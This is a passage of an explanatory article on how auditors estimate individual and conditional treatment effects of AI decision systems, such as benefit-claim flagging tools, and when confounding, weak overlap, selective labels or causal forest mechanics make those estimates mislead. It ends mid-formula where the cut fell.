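# Individual treatment effect estimates in audits of AI decision systems: how they are made and when they mislead

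## What an audit asks and the causal terms it needs

An individual treatment effect estimate is a statistical estimate of how much a treatment changed the outcome of one person in a dataset. Researchers built many of the methods for medicine and marketing, where the treatment is a drug or an advertisement. The treatment can also be a decision or recommendation that an AI system issues, which makes the estimates of interest to auditors. An audit of an AI decision system examines what the system does to the people it decides about. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by their tie to the organisation whose system they examine. Internal auditors are part of the organisation, and external auditors work for it under contract. Third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, have neither tie and often have little access to the system.

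Suppose a benefits agency's AI system flags some claims for extra review, and caseworkers see the flags and sometimes override them. The outcome that matters to claimants is whether their payments stop within the next six months. Some real agencies are similar. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which pays weekly compensation to injured people, uses a large language model to find claims for minor injuries that staff might suspend. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) reports that the model has flagged more than 2,100 claims since June 2026. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Both agencies stress that staff make the decisions.

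### Three questions an auditor might have

**What did a flag do to claimants?** Here the treatment is the flag and the outcome is an interruption of payments. Anything caseworkers do after seeing the flag, including overriding it, is part of its effect. Bradley reported that clinical advisors recommended suspension in about 15% of cases when ACC staff reviewed claims by hand, and in 23.5% with the tool. The gap does not measure the flag's effect, because the two sets of claims were chosen differently. A tool that is good at finding weak claims would produce the same gap even if a flag never changed how an advisor judged a given claim. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports that suspension letters have nearly quadrupled since 2021, but the trial of the tool began only in October 2025, so that count cannot show how much of the rise the tool caused.

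**Did access to the tool change caseworkers' decisions?** Now the treatment is access to the tool and the outcome is the caseworker's decision. *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* (Imai, 2026) describes a similar field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomised whether the judge in each case saw a pretrial risk score. Judges agreed with the score's bail recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they did not see it and 75.5% when they did. The share of arrestees who got cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, so an auditor who looked only at the overall bail rate would have missed the effect on agreement. Access can also have almost no effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool recommending job programmes, which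 the caseworkers largely ignored.

**Did a personal attribute change the score?** An auditor who can submit records to the system and see the scores can test this by submitting the same record twice with only the age changed. Cen and Alur call this kind of access black-box and argue that auditors need at least this much, partly because evidence from such queries is definitely about the system itself. But the test measures only the effect of changing the recorded field. Changing the field for gender or race leaves the person's schools, employers and addresses the same, though these might have been different had the person been of another gender or race. Liu and colleagues also note that scholars dispute whether it makes sense to treat race or gender as a cause at all.

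The question about flags is harder in one respect: nobody can run a claimant's next six months twice.

### Potential outcomes and four kinds of effect

Statisticians give every claimant two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the system flags the claim, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. Each equals 1 if the claimant's payments are interrupted and 0 if they are not. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). It is +1 when the flag causes an interruption, 0 when it changes nothing, and −1 when it prevents an interruption, for instance because a reviewer corrects outdated bank details that would otherwise have stopped a payment.

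The table lists five invented claimants. No agency ever has all the information in the columns up to "Individual effect". The last three columns contain what is in the agency's log.

| Claimant | Age band | Earnings | Y(1) | Y(0) | Individual effect | Flagged? | Y(1) in log | Y(0) in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | under 40 | steady | 1 | 0 | +1 | yes | 1 | ? |
| Owen | under 40 | steady | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | ? | 0 |
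| Mira | under 40 | varying | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | ? |
| Karl | 40 or over | varying | 1 | 0 | +1 | no | ? | 0 |
| Joan | 40 or over | varying | 0 | 1 | −1 | yes | 0 | ? |

With both outcomes in view, the other effects are plain averages. The average effect (ATE) over all five is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1)/5 = 0.2, so flagging everyone instead of no one would interrupt payments for one more claimant in five. A group effect is the same average within a named group: one third for claimants under 40 and zero for the rest. The conditional effect (CATE) is the average among people with the same recorded characteristics, here age band and earnings. For Ruth and Owen it is 0.5. For Karl and Joan it is 0, although a flag would harm him and help her. In symbols, with X for the recorded characteristics and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the population,

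$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)],\qquad \tau(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x],$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the conditional effect for people whose record is $x$. A group effect conditions on membership of the group instead.

Unlike the full view, the log records only one potential outcome per person, so individual effects can't be calculated from it. Ruth and Mira were both flagged and then lost their payments, but the flag caused only Ruth's loss, since Mira would have lost hers anyway. Comparing flagged with unflagged claimants is also misleading. Two of the three flagged claimants lost payments and neither of the unflagged ones did, a difference of 0.67, while the true average effect is 0.2.

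Software that reports "individual" effects cannot recover a person's unobserved potential outcome. It estimates the conditional average effect, $\tau(x)$, and prints the result beside a name, a practice that Vegetabile (2021) criticises in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects"*. A person's own effect is $\tau(x)$ plus a personal deviation, and *Flexible machine learning estimation of conditional average treatment effects* (2022) points out that this deviation cannot be identified from data without further assumptions.

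### What it takes to learn an average from a log

Estimating even the conditional effect requires three assumptions. Let T be 1 for a flagged claim and 0 for an unflagged one, and let Y be the outcome in the log.

*Consistency* is the assumption that Y = Y(T), meaning that each claimant's logged outcome is their Y(1) if they were flagged and their Y(0) if they were not. It can fail if "flagged" has no single meaning, for example because a flag is an urgent alert in one office and a line in a weekly list in another. It can also fail if one person's flag affects someone else, for example because reviews of flagged claims take up time that caseworkers would have spent fixing errors in other files. Data cannot verify consistency, as *Flexible machine learning estimation of conditional average treatment effects* notes.

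*Unconfoundedness* is the assumption that, among people with the same record, who gets the flag is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

$$\{Y(0),Y(1)\}\perp T\mid X.$$

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding fails when the flag and the outcome share a cause missing from X. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) gives this as its example of a violation. Liu and colleagues mention a frontline worker's impression of a person's demeanour, which can affect a decision without being recorded in a database.

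*Overlap* is the condition that people with any given record could have gone either way:

$$0<e(x)<1,\qquad e(x)=\Pr(T=1\mid X=x).$$

The quantity $e(x)$ is the propensity, the probability of a flag given the record. If the system flags everyone with Mira's record, no unflagged claimant exists to compare her with, and no amount of further data of the same kind will supply one. *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025) imposes a stricter version, in which the propensity stays at least some fixed distance away from both 0 and 1. That paper also sets out the short derivation that turns the conditional effect into something an auditor can calculate. Let $t$ be 1 for the outcome with a flag and 0 for the outcome without one. In both cases,

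$$\mathbb{E}[Y(t)\mid X=x]=\mathbb{E}[Y(t)\mid X=x,\,T=t]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\,T=t].$$

Unconfoundedness justifies the first equals sign, and overlap guarantees that the average after it is defined for both values of $t$. Consistency justifies the second, because it lets us replace the potential outcomes with recorded ones. The conditional effect $\tau(x)$ is therefore the interruption rate among flagged claimants with record $x$ minus the rate among unflagged claimants with that record. Averaging this difference over the records in a group gives the group effect, and averaging it over the whole population gives the average effect.

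A randomised trial guarantees unconfoundedness and overlap by design. Suppose the agency flagged eligible claims by tossing a coin. The toss is unrelated to the claimant's characteristics, recorded or not, so the flagged and unflagged groups differ only by chance. Overlap holds because the agency sets the probability of a flag at one half, or at another value strictly between 0 and 1. Consistency is still an assumption, because caseworkers might handle flags differently once they know a trial is under way.

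Randomising flags lets an audit estimate the effect of a *flag*, but it is not enough to estimate the effect of a *review*, because caseworkers still choose which flags to act on and which to override. The same problem arises in medicine when patients do not follow the treatment that a trial assigned to them. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) warns that estimating effects for people who follow the protocol again requires assuming that no confounder has gone unmeasured.

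### Why auditors want answers about persons

Ruth wants to know whether the flag caused her to lose the payments, and an ombudsman ruling on her case needs a view on that too. An average effect of 0.2 does not settle the question. Compensation raises the same difficulty, because a scheme that pays everyone who had a flag and then an interruption pays Mira as well as Ruth, and the agency may object that it owes Mira nothing for the flag. Sometimes the auditor has to look for the people harmed, because they don't know they have grounds to complain. Warren Forster, a lawyer who researches ACC, told Bradley that thousands of clients may not be aware of the part AI played in their suspension. The EU AI Act refers to a system's accuracy for specific persons as well as for groups.

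Published figures often fall well short of this. In October 2026 a British MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It gave no rates and did not rule out using a model to choose claims for review.

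A trial would be the best remedy, but auditors can rarely order one. Liu and colleagues describe experiments as costly and, depending on the intervention, ethically fraught. An agency that flagged people at random would put some of them at risk of losing income for reasons unrelated to their claims. Many audits also begin after the decisions have been made. Cen and Alur explain that New York City's rules on automated hiring tools require historical data for the mandatory bias audit and allow test data only when there is too little historical data. The auditor therefore often has only a log of whom the system flagged and what happened next. The assumptions may well fail in such a log, not least because the system computed the flags from the records themselves.

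### Differences that are not there

Methods such as causal forests and uplift models can estimate a different effect for almost every claimant in a log like this. Some of those differences may be real. A *spurious individualised effect* is an estimated difference between people's effects that comes from something other than a real difference. Its four sources are hidden confounding, noise, penalties and model choice.

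Hidden confounding can bias estimates by different amounts for different people. Suppose the system uses free-text case notes that the auditor never receives, and that notes about missed appointments are common for people with varying earnings and rare for everyone else. If missed appointments lead both to flags and to interruptions, the flag will look more harmful to people with varying earnings even if it affects everyone alike. Vegetabile simulated 1,000 datasets of 2,500 people each and analysed them with a regression of the correct form. The mean squared error of the estimated conditional effect was about 0.02 when unconfoundedness held, and about 5.7 when an unrecorded variable also influenced who got the treatment.

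Estimates are noisy when few claimants can be compared. The more characteristics an auditor conditions on, the fewer claimants share the same record, and *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* observes that there is usually too little data for direct comparisons at that level of detail. If flags had no effect and one claimant in five lost payments regardless, comparing 20 flagged with 20 unflagged claimants would give an estimate with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Estimates for two sets of claimants with identical true effects would therefore often differ by 15 or 20 points. ACC had a similar problem. Its own analysis found that the tool behaved fairly across gender, age and ethnicity, but ACC warned that low numbers in some age bands left the finding uncertain.

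Analysts limit noise with penalties, terms in the fitting procedure that pull a model towards simpler patterns, but penalties can create false differences in the estimated effect. If an analyst fits one penalised model to 500 flagged claims and another to 20,000 unflagged ones, then subtracts the predictions, the penalty will usually have flattened the model from the small sample more. Where interruptions become more common as earnings vary more, the flattened model understates that slope. The estimated effect of the flag then changes with earnings variability, even if the flag adds the same risk for everybody.

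The choice of model can also change the estimates. Imai used three algorithms to identify the patients who benefited exceptionally from oestrogen treatment in a trial of 252 men with late-stage prostate cancer. The estimated share of such patients was 18.8% with a causal forest, 32.2% with another tree-based method called BART, and 91.2% with the lasso, a penalised regression. The trial assigned treatment at random, so hidden confounding cannot explain these differences. The lasso also gave the weakest evidence of a gain, with a lower confidence bound of −6.3 months of survival on the average gain in its group, compared with +4.5 months for the causal forest's much smaller group.

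## What records of an AI system's decisions can and cannot show

Suppose the agency's system scores every claim from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 70 or more. If the auditor has every input to the score, unconfoundedness holds, because claimants with the same record get the same score and nothing outside the record can influence who is flagged. But the rule also violates overlap, because the propensity is 1 for records that score 70 or more and 0 for all others. No flagged claimant has an unflagged counterpart with the same record.

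*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) describes the same problem at a university that gives a scholarship to every applicant whose test score reaches a cutoff. Researchers can still estimate the effect near the cutoff by comparing similar applicants on either side, a design called regression discontinuity. Estimates for applicants far from the cutoff are extrapolations.

Suppose the interruption rate among unflagged claimants rises steadily with the score, from 5% at 30 to 13% just below 70. Among flagged claimants, it rises from 23% at 70 to 27% at 90. A model that extends the unflagged trend to 90 predicts an interruption rate of 17% there without a flag, so it estimates that the flag adds 10 percentage points. But the rate without a flag might rise faster above 70 and reach 27% at 90, in which case the flag has no effect there. Both possibilities fit the log equally well,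 because it contains no unflagged claimants with a score of 90.

*Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (2026) lists the usual responses to weak overlap, which are to extrapolate, report bounds, or switch to a population with better overlap, for example by dropping people with extreme propensities. When a strict cutoff decides who is flagged, dropping those people would leave nobody. Bounds don't require guessing the missing outcomes, but they are wide. If the rate without a flag at a score of 90 could be anything from 0% to 100%, the effect there is between −73 and +27 points. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) narrows the range for the average effect by using an ordinary estimate where overlap holds and worst-case bounds elsewhere. This works well only if few people lack overlap.

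Software may still print a precise estimate for a claimant at 90. Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation*, note that meta-learners, which build conditional effect estimates out of ordinary prediction models, often perform poorly where overlap is low. They improved accuracy on simulated and partly simulated data by penalising complexity more heavily there. A heavier penalty simplifies the estimate but can't supply data on the missing claimants. Confidence intervals may not reveal the problem either. In simulations reported in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025), the intervals from one weighting estimator contained the true effect less often as overlap worsened.

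### Outcomes that exist only after some decisions

The agency in the example records interruptions for every claimant, but it learns whether a claim contained an error only if someone reviews it. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In that paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds an example from child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for cases that staff chose to investigate.

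Selective labels can make error rates look like individual treatment effects. Suppose reviewers find errors in 30% of the claims they check from people with varying earnings and in 10% of those from people with steady earnings. The database stores "error found: 0" for every claim that nobody checked. A program that compares reviewed with unreviewed claims will report that a review raises errors by 30 percentage points for people with varying earnings and by 10 for people with steady earnings. Those numbers are only the rates at which reviewers found errors that were already in the claims.

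The same gap undermines claims about accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy measured on the observed outcomes may overstate a system's true accuracy where it matters most, for example if the people whom judges denied bail would not have reoffended. An assessment of whether a system meets the EU AI Act's requirement for appropriate accuracy may therefore be wrong.

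D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a microlending company. When the AI system would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, the repayment data showed which was right. When the AI system would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment data to check. Such applicants might make up 15% of the total, for example. Their default rate could be anything from zero to 100%, and the uncertainty about the AI system's performance grows in proportion to their share.

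De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard ways of reweighting the recorded outcomes to resemble the missing ones often fail, even when nothing else relevant is missing from the records. If officers refuse everyone with a certain record, there is nobody with that record to give extra weight to. Disagreement between officers helps, because one may approve an applicant whom another would have refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) presents a method that uses these differences.

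### What caseworkers saw and the log omits

Human discretion can restore overlap for flags too. Suppose caseworkers check each flag before it takes effect and can cancel it or add one of their own. The log will then contain flagged and unflagged claimants with the same record. (Overrides after a flag has taken effect do not help, because they are part of the flag's effect.)

But caseworkers have reasons for cancelling a flag, and the log may omit them. D'Amour calls such unrecorded inputs "intangibles". Take two offices whose claimants have identical records. In each office, half of the claims have a missing document, which the caseworker can see and the auditor cannot. Let U be 1 if the document is missing and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 for a flagged claim as before. The probability of an interruption is

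$$\Pr(Y=1)=0.10+0.10\,T+0.40\,U.$$

The flag therefore adds 0.10 to everyone's risk in both offices. In office A, flags don't depend on whether a document is missing, and half of all claims are flagged. In office B, 80% of the claims with a missing document and 20% of the others are flagged, which is also half of all claims.

| | Missing document, flagged claims | Missing document, unflagged claims | Interruptions, flagged claims | Interruptions, unflagged claims | Apparent effect |
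|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Office B | 80% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

The comparison is correct for office A. In office B, the missing document is 60 percentage points more common among flagged claims, which adds 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 to the apparent effect. A causal forest or uplift model given each claimant's office could estimate that flags do more than three times as much harm in office B as in office A.

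More data would not correct this error. With 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims in each office, a 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two apparent effects would run from about 0.06 to 0.42. With 10,000 of each, it would run from 0.22 to 0.26, and the auditor would become more confident of a difference that does not exist. Hidden confounding can also reverse the sign of an apparent effect. If office B's caseworkers tended to cancel flags on claims with missing documents, so that 20% of those claims and 80% of the others were flagged, the apparent effect would be −0.14, and the flag would seem to protect people.

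Office B's numbers would be the same without caseworkers if the system itself could read the scanned file and the auditor received only the structured fields. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025) observe in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* that businesses often design their information systems in ways that confound the data, for instance by showing advertisements to likely buyers.

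They still defend some uses of confounded data. A firm that wants to treat the people with the largest effects needs only the right ranking, and the ranking can still be correct if the bias is larger for people whose effects are larger. In tests on 7,700 benchmark datasets, a model built from confounded data sometimes supported decisions as good as those from a costly experiment. This is a good argument about targeting, but it helps an auditor much less, because an auditor usually needs to know how large the harm was, and in the two offices even the ranking is wrong.

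### When staff choose people by the size of the effect

The missing document changes the risk of an interruption but not the effect of a flag. Staff may also know something about the effect itself. Suppose caseworkers cancel flags for claimants who they know will struggle to answer a review letter. The claimants who keep their flags are then the ones whom flags harm least, so their outcomes understate what a flag would do to the others. Economists call it *essential heterogeneity* when unrecorded factors that change the size of an effect also influence who gets the treatment.

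*Assessing the properties of patient-specific treatment effect estimates from causal forest algorithms* (Brooks, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) tested causal forests on eleven simulated populations of 50,000 patients each. Six yes-or-no factors determined how much treatment raised a patient's chance of a cure, from 0 to 0.5, with an average of 0.25. The populations differed only in how much the decision-makers knew about individual effects, from nothing beyond the average to everything. By design, treatment choice was unrelated to a patient's chance of a cure without treatment, so the problem in office B could not arise.

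They then ran the forest twice on each population, once with all six factors and once without the two most influential ones. The table shows the average error for three of the populations, as a percentage of the true average effect in each group of patients.

| Decision-makers' knowledge of individual effects | Four factors, treated | Four factors, untreated | Six factors, treated | Six factors, untreated |
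|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.1% | −1.3% | −0.6% | −0.4% |
| Half | +0.3% | +37.4% | −3.6% | +4.8% |
| Full | −1.0% | +76.3% | −14.7% | +31.0% |

With four factors, the estimates were about right for treated patients in all eleven populations. For untreated patients, they were too high whenever decision-makers knew anything about individual effects. When decision-makers had full knowledge of those effects, the true average effect among untreated patients was 0.172, but the forest's average estimate was about 0.30. An auditor who used a similar log to predict how flags would affect people who have never been flagged could make the same kind of error, with estimates that are either too high or too low.

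Leaving out important information made overlap look better, so the usual check for overlap did not reveal the problem. Brooks and colleagues counted a patient as overlapping if the estimated propensity was between 0.05 and 0.95. With only four of the six factors, every patient passed, even in the population with the worst errors. With all six, only 68.8% of that population passed, and the estimates for the untreated patients who failed were on average 159% too high.

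Accurate averages for treated patients also do not imply accurate estimates for each patient. The two omitted factors could together add 0.262 to a patient's effect, so two treated patients with the same inputs to the forest could have effects that differ by 0.262.

### How strong would hidden confounding have to be?

An auditor who cannot see the missing document can still use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Sensitivity analysis under the $f$-sensitivity models* (2022) traces the method to a 1959 argument that, if smoking had no effect, a genetic factor would have to be nine times more common in smokers than in non-smokers to explain the data.

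For conditional effects, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2018), in *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding*, use the *marginal sensitivity model*. Let $e(x)$ be the propensity given the record, and let $e(x,u)$ be the propensity given the record and the hidden factor. The model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

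The parameter Γ limits how much the hidden factor can change the odds of treatment. If Γ is 1, the factor does not change the odds, and unconfoundedness holds. If Γ is 2, a claimant's true odds of a flag are between half and double the odds estimated from the record. In office B the estimated odds are 1, since half of the claims get a flag. The true odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 with a missing document and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 without one, so the correct value of Γ is 4.

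The auditor, who does not know this, might try Γ = 2. Half of office B's claimants had flags, and 52% of them lost payments. Nobody observed what flags would have done to the other half. Under the model, each outcome with a flag would be between half and twice as common among them as among the flagged claimants. Their interruption rate with a flag would then be between 26% and 76%, so the whole office's rate with a flag would be between 39% and 64%. By the same reasoning, the office's rate without a flag would be between 13.5% and 27%. The effect is then at least 0.39 − 0.27 = 0.12 and at most 0.64 − 0.135 ≈ 0.51. These are the tightest possible bounds, according to a formula in *B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023). The ranges below ignore sampling noise, which would widen them.

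| Γ | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.15 to 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.31 to 0.44 | −0.13 to 0.59 |

At Γ = 1.5 the two ranges already overlap, so the log no longer shows that flags do more harm in office B. It still supports the claim that flags do *some* harm in office B until Γ reaches about 2.9. In office A the same claim fails at about 1.3, even though the estimate there is exactly right. Sensitivity analysis measures how much confounding it would take to overturn a conclusion, not how much is present, so a large biased estimate can easily look more robust than a small correct one.

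The conclusion then depends on which values of Γ are plausible. Kallus and colleagues give a benchmark in their reanalysis of the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy both in a trial and in a large observational study. The observational data suggested that the therapy lowered blood pressure in women aged 62 to 73, while the trial showed the opposite trend with age. At Γ = 1.22, the observational ranges included zero for nearly all the women. The researchers then left each recorded characteristic out of the propensity model in turn and measured how much the odds of treatment changed. The largest change, a factor of 1.17, came from leaving out an indicator for light smoking, so a hidden characteristic that affected treatment only slightly more than light smoking did would be enough to undo the finding.

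This benchmark can fail if the recorded characteristics are all weak. Every field in office B's database might shift the odds by a factor of 1.2 or less, while the missing document shifts them by a factor of 4. The same value also means different things in different models. *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* (Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) uses a related model that compares two people with the same record but different hidden factors. In that model, office B's value is 16, because the odds are 4 for one claimant and 1/4 for the other.

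Many effects look fragile under this kind of analysis. Oprescu and colleagues used data on 9,915 people to study how eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, affected wealth. Analyses that assume unconfoundedness often find a strong positive effect, but at Γ of about 1.8, roughly half of the conditional effects could have been negative.

A similar analysis is possible with selective labels. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) assume a limit on how much outcomes can differ between people with the same record who were and were not selected. They take this approach because, they argue, it may be hard to reason about how hidden factors swayed past judges or managers. In data from a large Australian bank, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes when the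 analysis ignored hidden confounding. They calculated the "breakdown" level of confounding at which this gap would disappear, so that others can judge whether that level is realistic.

### Tests for hidden confounding

The log alone is not enough to detect hidden confounding, though detecting it would be better than guessing its strength. An office with no missing documents, where a flag really does raise the risk of an interruption from 0.18 to 0.52, would have a log just like office B's. No statistical test could tell these two offices apart without further assumptions or data. That includes the test for unmeasured confounding proposed in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025). The paper treats unconfoundedness as a reasonable assumption when the test finds nothing.

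Data from several sites can help somewhat. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026) tests whether conditional effects are the same across sites, such as countries or regions. With enough data, such a test would detect the gap between offices A and B, but it could not show its cause, because a mismatch between observational sites may come from confounding, real differences in effects, or both.

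A randomised trial can narrow down why a model's estimates of treatment effects are wrong. *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (Cui and Yang, 2026) proposes a two-stage test for a model fitted to observational data. The first stage sorts the trial's participants into groups and compares the model's average prediction in each group with the effect the trial found there. If they disagree, the second stage checks the model against observational data it has not seen. If the model fits that data, its disagreement with the trial suggests hidden confounding. If it does not, the model is poor, and there may be hidden confounding as well.

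In the first stage for office B, the auditor would compare a prediction of 0.34 with a trial result near 0.10. In the second, the auditor would find that 0.34 fits the rest of the log very well, and so would blame confounding. In Cui and Yang's simulations, the test detected the problem most often when they grouped the trial's participants by the factor missing from the observational data. A small trial that records which documents are missing could therefore be more useful than a larger one that does not. The method assumes that effects depend on people's characteristics in the same way in the trial and in the log. It also needs the observational data, because an auditor given only the fitted model can run the first stage but cannot tell confounding from bad modelling.

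## How causal forests estimate effects for people with similar records

A causal forest estimates how a treatment affects one person from the outcomes of people with similar records. An older method, nearest-neighbour matching, compares the flagged and unflagged claimants whose records are closest to that person's. But the analyst has to define "closest" in advance, and two claimants who match on the three fields that matter can be counted as far apart because they differ on dozens of others. Wager and Athey (2017) developed the causal forest in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* as a kind of nearest-neighbour method that uses the data to determine which fields matter.

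*How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?* (Rehill, 2024) reviewed 133 published applications of the method. At least 69 used grf, a free package from the method's developers, and most of the others did not name their software. Causal forests need unconfoundedness and overlap as much as any other method does. Of the 133 papers, 72 relied on recorded characteristics to rule out confounding, and only 23 reported any check of overlap.

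### Subtracting what the record predicts

The grf package starts with two ordinary predictions for every claimant. One is the propensity $e(x)$. The other is $m(x)$, the probability of an interruption given the record, ignoring the flag. Each comes from a random forest, which averages many decision trees fitted to random parts of the data. To keep a claimant's own outcome out of their prediction, the software averages only the trees that did not use that claimant's data. Such predictions are *out-of-bag*. The software then subtracts them from what actually happened, which leaves two residuals:

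$$\tilde Y_i=Y_i-\hat m(X_i),\qquad \tilde T_i=T_i-\hat e(X_i).$$

If a claimant had a 50% chance of being flagged and a 30% chance of having their payments interrupted, and both happened, the treatment residual is 0.5 and the outcome residual is 0.7.

The subtraction is meant to remove recorded confounding. If claimants with varying earnings get more flags and more interruptions, both predictions are higher for them, and subtracting the predictions removes the shared pattern. *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) tested this on simulated data. Subtracting the predictions cut the forest's mean squared error by 75% to 88% when the treatment had no effect but recorded characteristics influenced both treatment and outcome. It made almost no difference when there was no confounding.

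Out-of-bag predictions may not be enough to remove the bias. In simulations, *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning* (2024) found that this required cross-fitting, which divides the data into several parts and predicts each part with models fitted to the others. Athey and colleagues preferred out-of-bag predictions because they take little computation, but noted that their theory covers cross-fitting more precisely. Auditors can try both methods because grf lets them supply their own predictions.

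Neither version helps with confounders that the record leaves out, such as the missing document in office B.

The strict cutoff at 70 leaves no overlap, so a perfect propensity model would make every treatment residual zero, leaving nothing from which to estimate an effect. In practice, a fitted forest blurs the cutoff, so claimants who score 68 or 72 get propensities between 0 and 1. Any estimate for a claimant who scores 90 then depends on claimants near the cutoff and on errors in the propensity model.

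### Growing trees that separate different effects

The next stage grows a few thousand *causal trees*, each on a random subsample of the log. A tree starts with everyone in its subsample in one group and splits the group in two with a question about a single field, such as whether earnings varied by more than 20%. It keeps splitting the groups this way until they are small. The final groups are the tree's leaves.

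An ordinary prediction tree looks for groups with different outcomes. A causal tree looks for groups with different effects. At each step the algorithm takes a random selection of fields, tries the possible cut points, and aims for the split that maximises

$$\Delta(C_1,C_2)=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_P^2}\,\bigl(\hat\tau_1-\hat\tau_2\bigr)^2,$$

where $n_P$ is the number of people in the group, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers in the two new groups, and $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ are the estimated effects in them. The fraction favours even splits and the squared term favours different effects. Calculating two effects for every candidate split would be slow, so grf uses an approximation. It scores each person by how far they pull the current group's effect estimate up or down, then looks for the split that best separates high scores from low ones.

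This search can easily select a split because of noise. One split of a group of 200 claims might produce two halves with estimated effects of 0.20 and 0.10, for a score of 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025. Another might separate ten claimants from the other 190. Suppose five of the ten had flags and two of those five lost payments, while the five without flags all kept theirs. The estimated effect for the ten is then 0.40. If the estimate for the other 190 is 0.14, the second split scores 0.0475 × 0.26² ≈ 0.0032 and is selected. If one of the two people who lost payments had kept them, that split would have scored less than 0.0002.

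Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, proved that standard splitting rules keep producing lopsided splits like this one, however large the sample. They studied a randomised treatment with the same effect on everyone, so any difference a tree finds is noise. In this setting, the tree's largest error over all possible records can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, even while its average error is small. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for a particular claimant.

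The guarantees for causal forests rest on the assumption that every split leaves at least a fixed share of people on each side, which standard splitting rules may not do. Requiring larger leaves reduces noise in the estimates, but it can group together people whose effects differ.

### Keeping splitting and estimation apart

The algorithm put the ten claimants in their own group because their outcomes looked unusual, so estimating the group's effect from those same outcomes would exaggerate it. *Honest estimation* avoids this by randomly dividing each tree's subsample into two halves. The algorithm uses one half to choose the splits and the other to estimate the effects. Because the outcomes in the second half didn't influence how the group was formed, the estimate of its effect is correct on average.

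The algorithm draws new halves of the data for every tree, so each claimant helps to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others.

Honest estimation removes the exaggeration but not the noise, because the second half of the data may also have only a few people in that leaf. Cattaneo and colleagues found that honest estimation barely improves the worst-case error.

### From the trees to one claimant's estimate

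The forest now has to produce an estimate for one record, $x$. In each tree, the claimants who share a leaf with $x$ split a weight of 1 equally, and everyone else gets 0. Averaging over all $B$ trees gives each claimant $i$ a similarity weight:

$$\alpha_i(x)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf 1\{i\in L_b(x)\}}{|L_b(x)|},$$

where $L_b(x)$ is the set of claimants in the same leaf as $x$ in tree $b$, counting only those in the tree's estimation half. Someone who shares a leaf of four with $x$ in one tree, a leaf of ten in a second, and no leaf in a third has an average weight of (0.25 + 0.10 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.12 over those trees.

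The last step is a weighted regression of the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, give the formula as

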